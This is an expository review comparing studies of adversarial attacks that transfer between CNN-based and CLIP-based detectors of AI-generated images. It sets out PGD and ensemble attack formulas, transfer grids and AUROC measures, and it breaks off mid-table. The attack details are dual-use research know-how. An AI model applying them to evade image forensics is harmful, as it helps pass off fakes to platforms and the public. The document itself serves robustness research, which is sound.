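# Transferability of adversarial examples between CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors of AI-generated images

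## What are CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

A detector of AI-generated images takes an image and scores how likely it is that a generative model, rather than a camera, produced it. Most current detectors use one of two kinds of neural network. The older kind is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds up its description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The newer kind adds a classifier to CLIP, a model pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images paired with text.

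As with image classifiers in general, an attacker with access to either kind of detector can compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that reverses its classification. The altered image is an *adversarial example*. Sometimes the same pattern also fools a second detector that was not used to compute it, in which case the attack *transfers*. The detector used to compute the pattern is the *surrogate*, and the second detector is the *target*. Early studies of such attacks covered only CNNs. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) aimed to extend this work to CLIP-based detectors in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*.

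CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors both turn an image's pixels into a score, but they compute that score differently. *RAID*, a benchmark of adversarial images (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), defines a detector as a function $f_\theta$ with learned weights $\theta$. The function maps an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, to a score between 0 and 1. The detector classifies an image as generated when its score reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

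### CNN-based detectors

A CNN slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring pixels, and the next layer applies its own filters to the result. The network gradually shrinks the grid of results, so late layers combine information from wide areas of the image. The last layer turns the resulting features into a score.

The reference design is the Wang detector, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. It is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and then trained on 720,000 images, half of them real. The other half comes from ProGAN, with a separate version of the generator for each of 20 types of object. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), the dominant type of image generator before diffusion models. During training,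 the team blurred and JPEG-compressed images at random, then cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels. Blurring and comp ressing half the images greatly improved detection on two generators absent from the training data. Average precision (a threshold-free score with chance at 50) rose from 67.0 to 98.1 on GauGAN and from 72.2 to 88.2 on BigGAN.

A standard ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its input in the very first layer. This does little harm when the task is recognising cats, but it matters a lot in forensics, because many generators enlarge small internal grids into full images and leave faint, regular, high-frequency patterns that shrinking the image largely erases. In *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?*, Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) left out the early downsampling, an idea they took from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Accuracy rose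 by about 15% on average. It rose from 59.2% to 93.5% on BigGAN, but fell from 99.3% to 94.7% on the low-resolution ProGAN images that resembled the training data.

In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) tested this modified network on images from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. When trained on ProGAN images, the network correctly labelled only 58.1% of a resized and compressed test set of real and Stable Diffusion images. When it was trained on 200,000 images from Latent Diffusion, a close relative of Stable Diffusion, its accuracy rose to 99.7%, but on DALL·E 2 it stayed near chance, at 50.4%. Later researchers call this architecture, with its full-resolution first layer and heavy augmentation, the Corvi detector.

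### CLIP-based detectors

That last figure illustrates the problem that made CLIP attractive. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) ran the Wang detector on real photographs and images from Latent Diffusion. It labelled 99.61% of the real images correctly, but only 3.05% of the generated ones. They argue that training on ProGAN teaches the detector to look for ProGAN-like fingerprints and to classify anything without them as real, including images from new generators with different fingerprints. They call the real class a "sink" class because it collects these images by default.

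Their remedy was to classify images in a feature space that had not been trained to separate real images from generated ones, namely that of CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, and *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024) describes how it works. The encoder cuts the image into square patches. In the ViT-L/14 version, each patch is 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each patch becomes a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, which a linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a *token*. The encoder adds one extra token, the CLS token, which comes to summarise the whole image, and it adds a position code to every token. The tokens then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each of which updates every token using information from all the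 others, however far apart their patches are. An early CNN layer, by contrast, combines information only from neighbouring parts of the image.

Ojha and colleagues built a simple detector, UnivFD, on this encoder. The encoder is *frozen*, meaning that its weights don't change during training, and it outputs a vector of 768 numbers. A single linear layer, the only part that is trained, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. With the same ProGAN training data as the Wang detector, UnivFD was 23.39 points more accurate on diffusion and autoregressive generators absent from training. The scale of the pre-training seems to matter, since an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet alone did not work.

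In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to features from CLIP's next-to-last layer, using pairs of real and generated images that shared a caption. Only ten pairs from a single generator were enough for good detection across families of GANs and diffusion models on undamaged images. Results on commercial tools such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly were clearly weaker, though still competitive with detectors trained on far more data. Results like these explain why CLIP features spread so fast, because new generators appear constantly and a detector that needs retraining for each one always lags behind.

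A linear layer on a frozen CLIP encoder can miss a generator's traces, because CLIP's last layer mostly encodes what an image depicts and the traces are in fine detail. Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector, RINE, also keeps the encoder frozen but uses the CLS token from every transformer block. A small network projects these tokens into a new feature space, learned weights determine how much each block contributes to each feature, and a classifier produces the score. On 20 test sets, RINE's average accuracy was 10.6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, UnivFD (80.9%).

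The CLIP encoder can also be trained instead of frozen. Two of the four CLIP-based detectors that De Rosa and colleagues test use a smaller CLIP encoder with two added layers, and training adjusts the whole network. These detectors keep CLIP's architecture, with its patches and attention, but not its exact weights. UnivFD and RINE, by contrast, use the same frozen encoder, ViT-L/14, so they share every weight below their added layers.

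DRCT, the last of the recurring designs, is a training method. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reason that a classifier that can detect generated images closely resembling real ones will also catch cruder ones. To make these hard cases, they use a diffusion model to add noise to a real image and remove it again, which produces a reconstruction that shows the same scene but carries the model's traces. A contrastive loss then pushes the features of real images and reconstructions apart. DRCT has versions with a ConvNeXt backbone (a modernised CNN) and a CLIP backbone, which makes it useful for comparing the two families under the same training method.

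The table lists the five designs with the labels that Eddoubi and colleagues give them.

| Detector | Backbone | Distinguishing feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | ResNet-50 | Blur and JPEG augmentation | W20 |
| Corvi | ResNet-50 | No downsampling in the first layer | Co23 |
| UnivFD | CLIP, frozen | One linear layer on the final features | O23 |
| RINE | CLIP, frozen | Features from all transformer blocks | K24 |
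| DRCT | ConvNeXt or CLIP | Contrastive training on diffusion reconstructions | Ch24CN, Ch24C |

These names refer to designs, and the weights differ from study to study. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained Wang, Corvi and UnivFD on their own data because the published Wang weights ranked their images slightly worse than chance. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, retrained Corvi and UnivFD on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and De Rosa and colleagues trained all eight of their detectors on one shared dataset. So the versions of UnivFD in different studies have the same encoder but different last layers.

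### Computing the perturbation

Every attack in these studies starts from the same optimisation problem. Mavali and colleagues write it as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{x'}{\arg\max}\; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a generated image equals $-\log f(x')$ and grows as the score $f(x')$ falls towards 0. The attacker tries to maximize the loss while keeping the image within a distance $\epsilon$, called the *budget*, of the original.

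The cheapest way to attack the problem takes one step. Training already requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights; the same machinery gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), keeps only the sign of that gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

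Each colour value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whatever the size of its gradient. This follows from limiting the change to each colour value separately. For small changes $\delta$, the loss grows by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at value $i$. Because the limits are independent, the best choice is to change every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. The sum has that many terms, all positive or zero, so changes too small to notice one by one can add up to a large change in the score.

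Some papers print the formula with a minus sign. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the sign is negative because the step lowers the loss for a wrong label that the attacker chooses. A detector has only two labels, so with cross-entropy both versions produce the same step.

The one-step method trusts the gradient at the original image, and that gradient goes stale as the image moves away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the notation of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), with the current image $x^t$ written out in the gradient, the update is

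$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection $\Pi$ moves an image that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed one. When the budget limits each colour value separately, the projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. A second clip keeps the result inside the valid range of pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes for the one-step method.

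Mavali and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A pixel value pushed in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after four steps and stays there, while others can still change direction. More steps do not necessarily help an attack transfer to another detector. Eddoubi and colleagues also stop at ten, arguing that longer optimisation tends to fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

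The subscript $p$ in the constraint specifies the *norm*, which is how the size of a change is measured. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm allows each value to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a perturbation can change some values a lot if it changes others less. PGD for the 2-norm scales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking the sign of each entry.

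Perturbation budgets are hard to compare across studies that use different norms. Eddoubi and colleagues use the ∞-norm with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. De Rosa and colleagues run PGD under the 2-norm and label their two main strengths 8 and 16. They report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means closer to the original) above 36 decibels for strength 8 and above 30 for strength 16. An 8/255 perturbation that changed every colour value by the full 8 levels would have a ratio of about 30 decibels. De Rosa and colleagues' strength 8 therefore alters images less, on average, than an 8/255 perturbation can.

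A change can stay within the budget and still be visible. Eddoubi and colleagues measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, between their perturbed images and the originals. It averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and they decline to call the perturbations imperceptible. The two larger budgets are better treated as stress tests than as realistic models of a careful forger.

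### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the target's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients and run PGD on it directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has neither. In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker knows part of the design, such as the backbone. For a detector built on frozen CLIP, that is most of the model, because the encoder is public and only the small classifier on top is secret. De Rosa and colleagues instead use the terms partial and zero knowledge. Eddoubi and colleagues use only white-box and black-box, so they count an attack on UnivFD computed on RINE as black-box even though the two detectors share an encoder.

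An attacker without access to the target's gradients can use a query attack or a transfer attack. A *query attack* sends many slightly different images to the target and uses the returned scores to estimate which changes help. A *transfer attack* computes the perturbation offline on a surrogate model and submits only the finished image. Mavali and colleagues describe transfer attacks as more efficient and stealthier, but add that their success depends on how similar the surrogate and target are. Query attacks don't depend on this similarity, so a detector with a low transfer rate may still be vulnerable to them.

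Attackers can also hedge across surrogates. An *ensemble attack* maximises the average loss of several detectors at once:

$$\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta_m).$$

To test transfer fairly, Eddoubi and colleagues attack each detector with a perturbation computed on all the others in their pool, which form a *leave-one-out* ensemble. Another common way to improve transfer is the diverse-input attack, which randomly resizes or pads the image at each step so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel alignment.

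### Reading a transfer matrix

Studies of transfer report their results as a square grid. Each row is a surrogate detector, each column is a target detector, and each cell shows how well perturbations computed on the surrogate fool the target. The diagonal cells are white-box results, because the surrogate and target are the same detector, and the remaining cells measure transfer.

De Rosa and colleagues list their four CNN-based detectors first and their four CLIP-based ones second, so the 64 cells of their grid fall into four blocks. The top-left block (CNN to CNN) and the bottom-right block (CLIP to CLIP) contain the 8 white-box cells and 24 cells of same-family transfer. The other two blocks contain 32 cells of cross-family transfer, with CNN surrogates at the top right and CLIP surrogates at the bottom left. Eddoubi and colleagues list their seven detectors alphabetically, so the families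 are interleaved. Their grid also includes a detector outside the five designs, Ca24, a modified ResNet-50 that classifies patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

At a budget of 16/255, the cell in row O23 and column W20 reads 0.93/5.5. This means that perturbations computed on UnivFD leave the Wang detector with an AUROC of 0.93, a relative drop of 5.5%. The reverse attack, from Wang to UnivFD, is in row W20 and column O23. Comparing the two cells is a way to check for *asymmetric* transfer, but they describe different targets, and a detector that is fragile against every attack will have large relative drops throughout its column.

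### Two measures of success

The numbers in the cells come in two kinds, and confusingly both go by names like "attack success rate".

The *flip rate*, which De Rosa and colleagues report, is the share of images whose predicted label becomes wrong at a fixed threshold. It is useful in practice because a platform that acts on a detector's output needs a threshold, but it depends on which threshold is chosen. It also cannot distinguish a strong attack from a detector that was already weak on clean images, which is why Mavali and colleagues leave out this kind of measure.

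The alternative builds on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance, and no threshold enters. The relative AUROC drop divides the loss by the starting value:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

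If an attack lowers a detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.50, the relative drop is 0.49/0.99, or only 49.5%, but the detector now ranks images no better than chance. If the AUROC falls to 0, the drop is 100% and the ranking is inverted, so every real image scores above every generated one. This can happen because the attacks perturb both classes, pushing generated images towards "real" and real ones towards "generated".

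The percentage drop that corresponds to chance also depends on the detector's clean AUROC. DRCT's CLIP version has a clean AUROC of only 0.73 in the evaluation by Eddoubi and colleagues, so a drop of 31.5% brings it to chance. The drop can also be negative if a perturbation improves the ranking. At 32/255, they report a drop of −4.5% for attacks transferred from the patch-based Ca24 to DRCT's CLIP version.

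Flip rate and AUROC can lead to opposite conclusions about an attack. If every real image scores 0.10 after the attack and every generated one scores 0.45, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses every generated image, yet its AUROC is a perfect 1, and lowering the threshold would fix every error. Milder gaps occur even without an attack. When Corvi and colleagues tested their ProGAN-trained network on resized and compressed Latent Diffusion images, its AUROC was 0.894 but its accuracy was only 52.4%. A flip rate from one study therefore cannot be compared directly with a relative drop from another, even where both papers use the same column heading.

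## How well do attacks transfer within and between the two families?

Two early studies of transfer between forensic detectors, both older than CLIP, reached opposite conclusions. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) tested small CNNs that detect resizing and median filtering, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. They gave the surrogate and target different training photos, different architectures or both, and ran two attacks at two strengths each, for 32 combinations in total. In just six of these, more than half of the attacked images also fooled the target. They concluded that adversarial examples in image forensics generally do not transfer.

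That count depends heavily on how faint the attacks were. The weaker version of the gradient-based attack changed pixels by about a quarter of one brightness level on average and never fooled a target on more than 18.1% of images. The stronger version changed them by about 2.5 levels, which is less than a third of the 8/255 budget that later work treats as small. It transferred on 80 to 94% of images against the median-filter detectors, even when architecture and training photos both differed, but it transferred well in only one of the four resizing combinations. The attack also stopped as soon as it had fooled the surrogate, which may have reduced transfer further because such an image lies only just past one detector's boundary.

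Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked the Wang detector with perturbations computed on a surrogate classifier. They trained the surrogate on a million images, half real and half from ProGAN, the generator also used to train the Wang detector. The surrogate made about three times as many errors as the Wang detector, but the perturbations still lowered the Wang detector's AUROC from about 0.95 to 0.22, far below chance. So an attacker doesn't need a good copy of a detector, at least when both have learned from the same generator. Part of the reason may be that such classifiers are easy to fool. With full access to the Wang detector, making it miss half of the generated images took less than a sixteenth of the distortion needed to reduce an ImageNet classifier of the same architecture to chance.

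### Three studies that include both families

De Rosa and colleagues ran the most controlled of the later experiments. They trained all eight detectors on the same set of photographs and latent-diffusion images, so differences in training images cannot explain weak transfer between detectors. The CNN-based detectors are three versions of ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. The CLIP-based ones are two frozen encoders of different sizes, each with one linear layer, and two fine-tuned encoders that differ only in their training augmentation.

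They attacked 1,000 photographs and 1,000 latent-diffusion images in four ways: PGD, the diverse-input attack, an attack that optimises over compressed, resized and blurred copies of the image, and a universal attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image. The generated test images are the same type as those in the training set, which is the easiest situation for a detector, but the team reports similar results on ProGAN images.

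Mavali and colleagues chose harder test material. They took 500 images, half of them real, from each of three collections:

- Synthbuster, from which they used uncompressed photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4;
- Chameleon, whose generated images had passed for real with human viewers;
- a set of GPT-4o images, which they combined with photographs from Synthbuster.

The four detectors are Corvi, UnivFD and the two versions of DRCT. All four were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, so the GPT-4o images, at least, came from a generator not used in their training. Every attack kept its perturbation within 8/255 in the ∞-norm.

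Eddoubi and colleagues use the largest test set, with 1,000 photographs and 4,000 generated images, 1,000 from each of four text-to-image models. Each generated image has the same file format and compression strength as the photograph whose caption was its prompt, which reduces the risk that a detector separates the classes by compression alone. The October 2026 version of their paper gives complete transfer grids for 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The grids' main weakness for comparing the two families is that training data varies along with architecture, because four of the seven detectors were retrained on images like those in the test set and the other three kept their published weights.

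None of the detectors withstands an attack computed on itself. In De Rosa and colleagues' experiments, the three attacks that tailor the perturbation to each image succeeded on 100% of images for every detector at both strengths, and the universal attack succeeded on more than 70%. At 16/255, the detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues tested lost at least 93.7% of their AUROC to perturbations computed on the same detector. Poor transfer therefore doesn't show that a target is robust. A perturbation of the same size can fool it, but the surrogate's gradients did not lead to one.

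### Within a family

CLIP-based detectors are highly vulnerable to each other's perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, each of the six CLIP-to-CLIP attacks tested by Eddoubi and colleagues lowered the target's AUROC by 77.6 to 95.4%, to between 0.03 and 0.20. Mavali and colleagues found a similar effect at 8/255, where perturbations from DRCT's CLIP version lowered UnivFD's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.180. Shared weights may contribute, since UnivFD and RINE use the same frozen encoder. But one of the two attacks between them was the weakest of the six, so sharing an encoder does not guarantee the strongest transfer.

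Transfer between the two ResNet-50 designs, Wang and Corvi, is stronger still, with drops of 93.3 and 99.3% at 16/255. The ConvNeXt version of DRCT is very vulnerable to perturbations from the ResNets, but its own perturbations hardly affect them. Mavali and colleagues found a similar imbalance between this detector and Corvi. De Rosa and colleagues also report that, within each family, attacks transfer very well between some pairs of detectors but not others.

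The table groups the relative AUROC drops in Eddoubi and colleagues' three grids. It leaves out the patch-based Ca24, which has a far smaller receptive field than the other CNNs. The figures in brackets are simple averages over the pairs in each row.

| Surrogate and target | Pairs | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both CLIP-based | 6 | 73.3 to 96.2% (89.0) | 77.6 to 95.4% (90.3) | 75.4 to 98.7% (92.4) |
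| Wang and Corvi | 2 | 90.7 and 99.1% | 93.3 and 99.3% | 98.5 and 100% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt with Wang or Corvi | 4 | 2.7 to 86.7% (38.1) | 3.6 to 90.8% (42.0) | 4.3 to 98.4% (47.9) |
| One CNN-based, one CLIP-based | 18 | −2.2 to 33.2% (9.6) | 2.2 to 52.4% (16.5) | 4.8 to 61.1% (22.8) |

A larger budget adds little in the first two rows. With a CLIP-based surrogate and a CLIP-based target, attacks cause an average drop of 89.0% at 8/255, and quadrupling the budget adds only 3.4 points. So strong same-family transfer doesn't require the visible perturbations that make the larger budgets unrealistic.

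### Between the families

The same attacks transfer much less across families. At 16/255, the 18 cross-family drops in the table average 16.5%, and eleven of them are below 10%. The largest, 52.4%, is well below the smallest drop between two CLIP-based detectors, 77.6%. The budget matters more here. The average more than doubles between 8/255 and 32/255, but at 32/255 it is still about a quarter of the CLIP-to-CLIP figure.

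De Rosa and colleagues report upper bounds rather than averages. The cross-family flip rate stayed below 46% at strength 8 and below 64% at strength 16. They describe cross-family success as always very low, which fits their grid as a whole better than it fits these bounds. The test set is half real and half generated, so a detector that mislabels 46% of it is barely better than chance. If any pair of detectors came close to that bound, the target was no longer useful at a strength that they say leaves no visible artefacts.

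The gap is narrower in Mavali and colleagues' results. Averaged over pairs, AUROC fell from 87.5 on clean images to 60.4 under cross-family attack and to 25.7 under same-family attack. Individual cross-family attacks left AUROCs between 16.4 and 80.5, relative drops of 12 to 81%. The 81% drop came from an attack between the two versions of DRCT, and the other seven drops were between 12 and 32%. Mavali and colleagues call transferred PGD attacks largely ineffective, except between well-aligned pairs. That seems to understate their effect, since few platforms would keep using a detector whose AUROC is 60 when chance is 50.

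Three of the 18 cross-family attacks at 16/255 left the target with an AUROC of 0.49 or less, which is chance or slightly worse. Eddoubi and colleagues' conclusion that a single surrogate is effective only against targets of its own family is therefore too strong as a general rule. It does hold for Wang and Corvi as targets, since no CLIP-based surrogate lowered their AUROC by more than 5.5% at that budget. A shared family does not guarantee success either, as the ConvNeXt detector's perturbations show.

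All three studies test few detectors, and those detectors differ in more than architecture. Six or eight detectors can't show whether the family itself matters or something that happens to go with it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) addressed this with 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pre-training and five training sets. Three backbones are CNNs and three are transformers, though none of the transformers is CLIP.

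With 60 detectors, there are 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors for each attack, enough to compare pairs that match in everything except the property of interest. To test the effect of family, Mamede and colleagues compared CNN-to-CNN and transformer-to-transformer pairs with mixed pairs, leaving out pairs with identical backbones. Transfer was significantly higher within a family. One of their two attacks was AutoAttack, a standard set of several attack methods. Under AutoAttack, an identical backbone increased transfer by 22.3 percentage points. Pre-training and training data also had significant effects.

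They also averaged success rates over all pairs of different detectors, including same-family pairs. At 8/255, the mean was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for an attack that optimises over slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the image. Transfer between two arbitrary detectors is thus usually weak, and the near-total collapses between CLIP-based detectors reported above are not typical of neural detectors in general.

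### Comparison with random noise

Any change to an image can disturb a detector that relies on faint pixel patterns, so part of a cross-family drop may be unrelated to the surrogate. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise, clipped to the same budget as the attack. Depending on the budget, the noise lowered AUROC by 9.8 to 15.9%, averaged over the seven detectors. Their joint attack on all detectors except the target lowered it by 64.8 to 86.8% on the same images.

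The random-noise control is convincing evidence that the joint attack does more than corrupt the image. Single-surrogate attacks across families, however, do little or no better than noise. Their average drop at 8/255 is 9.6%, no larger than that from random noise, and at 16/255 it is 16.5%, only just above the noise range. Many of the small figures in the grid may therefore not reflect transfer, in the sense of a weakness that surrogate and target share.

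The comparison is rough because the noise result is an average over all seven detectors, including Ca24, and detectors probably differ a lot in how they react to noise. Wang and Corvi lose less than 6% to CLIP-based perturbations at 16/255, which is below the average loss to noise, so they may be less sensitive to noise than the others. Separating transfer from corruption in a single cell would require the noise result for that cell's target detector.

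An AUROC well below 0.5 is better evidence of transfer. Noise contains no information about which images are real, so it should usually make the two classes harder to separate and move AUROC towards 0.5. An adversarial perturbation can make the detector rate real images as more likely to be fake than generated ones, which pushes AUROC below 0.5. By this standard, the attack between the two DRCT versions that left an AUROC of 0.164 in Mavali and colleagues' study is real cross-family transfer. A fall from 0.94 to 0.89 could come from either transfer or noise.

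### Why the figures cannot be combined into one rate

The three studies can't be merged into a single estimate, such as cross-family attacks succeeding about a third of the time, if only because flip rates and AUROC drops measure different things. For example, when Mavali and colleagues attacked DRCT's CLIP version with perturbations from its ConvNeXt version, AUROC fell from 87.7 to 62.3, a relative drop of 29%. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 76.5% to 52.8%, so 47.2% of the labels were wrong, but the detector had already mislabeled 23.5% of the clean images.

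The same experiment can be reported as an error rate of 47.2% or a drop of 29%. The error rate makes the cross-family attack look remarkably successful next to De Rosa and colleagues' ceiling of 46%, but the drop looks moderate next to Eddoubi and colleagues' range. Mamede and colleagues use another measure, which counts only manipulated images that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

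The budgets don't match either, because De Rosa and colleagues ran PGD under the 2-norm and the other two teams used the ∞-norm. The 2-norm lets an attack concentrate its changes where the surrogate is most sensitive, which could help or hurt transfer to a different architecture. Comparing the studies doesn't show which, because their detectors and images also differ.

Mavali and colleagues' study and Eddoubi and colleagues' grid at 8/255 both include Corvi, UnivFD and the two versions of DRCT, with nearly the same norm, budget and measure. Both teams ran PGD for ten steps. For these four detector designs, the four same-family attacks produce almost identical average relative drops, 70.4% in the former study and 69.9% in the latter. The eight cross-family attacks produce an average drop of 31.3% for Mavali and colleagues and 7.6% for Eddoubi and colleagues, a factor of four. With so few pairs,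 the close agreement on same-family attacks may be partly luck. The two studies' disagreement on cross-family attacks is too large to ignore, and it must come from the remaining differences, such as the retrained weights, the test images and details of image preparation.

In Mavali and colleagues' results, Corvi's resistance to CLIP-based perturbations depends heavily on the test images. On Synthbuster, where it separates real from generated images perfectly without an attack, it loses only 4.5 to 6.0% of its AUROC. On Chameleon, where its clean AUROC is 63.0, it loses 57 to 58% and ranks images far worse than chance. The Synthbuster figures are close to those of Eddoubi and colleagues, whose version of Corvi also had a nearly perfect clean score.

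UnivFD is more vulnerable to CNN-based perturbations on the dataset where it performs better. These perturbations lower its AUROC by about 20% on Synthbuster, where its clean AUROC is 95.9. On Chameleon, where its clean AUROC is 79.2, perturbations from one of the two CNN-based surrogates lower it by 7%, and those from the other slightly raise it. Cross-family transfer rates therefore depend on the pair of detectors and the images, but in each study's own results, perturbations work much better on average within a family than between families.

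## Is transfer equally strong in both directions?

Transfer between the families is about equally strong in both directions when averaged over all pairs, at least in the largest of the three studies. Eddoubi and colleagues' grid at 16/255 contains nine pairs of one CNN-based and one CLIP-based detector, again excluding the patch-based Ca24. Perturbations from the CNN-based detectors lower the AUROC of the CLIP-based ones by 16.8% on average, and the average drop in the opposite direction is 16.2%. The averages are also close at 8/255 (9.7% and 9.6%) and at 32/255 (23.5% and 22.0%).

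Individual pairs are far less balanced. The table shows the relative AUROC drop for each pair in both directions. The 16/255 columns come from Eddoubi and colleagues' grid, and the 8/255 columns are calculated from AUROCs that Mavali and colleagues averaged over their three image collections.

| CNN-based | CLIP-based | CNN to CLIP, 16/255 | CLIP to CNN, 16/255 | CNN to CLIP, 8/255 | CLIP to CNN, 8/255 |
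|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | UnivFD | 7.3% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Wang | RINE | 35.2% | 3.8% | – | – |
| Wang | DRCT-CLIP | 2.2% | 4.3% | – | – |
| Corvi | UnivFD | 9.9% | 4.2% | 15.2% | 25.9% |
| Corvi | RINE | 41.4% | 4.4% | – | – |
| Corvi | DRCT-CLIP | 7.5% | 3.6% | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | UnivFD | 3.4% | 21.6% | 11.9% | 31.7% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | RINE | 26.9% | 52.4% | – | – |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt | DRCT-CLIP | 17.0% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 80.8% |

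### Fragile targets at 16/255

Perturbations crafted on CLIP-based detectors lower the AUROC of the two ResNets, Wang and Corvi, by only 3.6 to 5.5%. Perturbations crafted on Wang and Corvi lower RINE's AUROC by 35.2 and 41.4%, respectively, but lower that of UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP by at most 9.9%. DRCT-ConvNeXt, by contrast, is generally more affected by CLIP-based perturbations than the CLIP-based detectors are by its own. Its AUROC falls by 21.6 to 52.4%, while theirs falls by 3.4 to 26.9%.

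These opposite tendencies cancel out in the average. Seven of the 18 drops exceed 10%, and in six of those the target is either RINE or DRCT-ConvNeXt. The grid is therefore better described as having two vulnerable targets, one in each family, than a strong and a weak direction. Transfer between DRCT-ConvNeXt and the ResNets in its own family was similarly asymmetric.

The near-equal averages across the nine pairs also depend on which detectors are included. Perturbations from the three CLIP-based surrogates reduce Ca24's performance by 27.8 to 31.8%, while Ca24's perturbations reduce theirs by 0.6 to 18.5%. Including Ca24 would make average transfer stronger from CLIP to CNN (19.5%) than from CNN to CLIP (14.5%).

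For several pairs, neither direction is clearly stronger. DRCT-CLIP's perturbations, for example, lower Corvi's AUROC by 2.9% at a budget of 8/255, 3.6% at 16/255 and 4.8% at 32/255. Corvi's perturbations raise DRCT-CLIP's AUROC by 2.2% at 8/255, but lower it by 7.5% at 16/255 and 15.5% at 32/255. The stronger direction therefore changes with the budget, and at the smaller budgets both figures are below the average loss to random noise. In the two clear asymmetries, ResNets against RINE and CLIP-based detectors against DRCT-ConvNeXt, the stronger direction is the same at all three budgets.

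DRCT-CLIP's small drops can mislead because its clean AUROC was only 0.73, and the published drops imply a value nearer 0.70 on the images used for the grid. It can therefore lose only about 0.2 before it reaches chance, whereas Corvi can lose almost 0.5. The 7.5% drop from Corvi's perturbations removes about a quarter of DRCT-CLIP's margin above chance, while the 3.6% drop from DRCT-CLIP's perturbations removes about 7% of Corvi's. The gap between the two directions is then fairly large, although it looks negligible in relative drops. Between the two DRCT versions, transfer from DRCT-CLIP is still the stronger direction. Its perturbations remove DRCT-ConvNeXt's whole margin, while DRCT-ConvNeXt's perturbations remove a little over half of DRCT-CLIP's.

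### The image collection can reverse a pair

In Mavali and colleagues' averages, transfer is stronger from CLIP to CNN than the reverse for all four pairs. The mean drop is 41.8% from CLIP to CNN and 20.9% in the other direction. The gap is largest between the two DRCT versions, while DRCT-CLIP and Corvi affect each other almost equally.

These averages combine three image collections with very different results, which the next table shows separately. Each cell gives the drop for CNN-to-CLIP transfer first and CLIP-to-CNN transfer second.

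| Pair | Synthbuster | Chameleon | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
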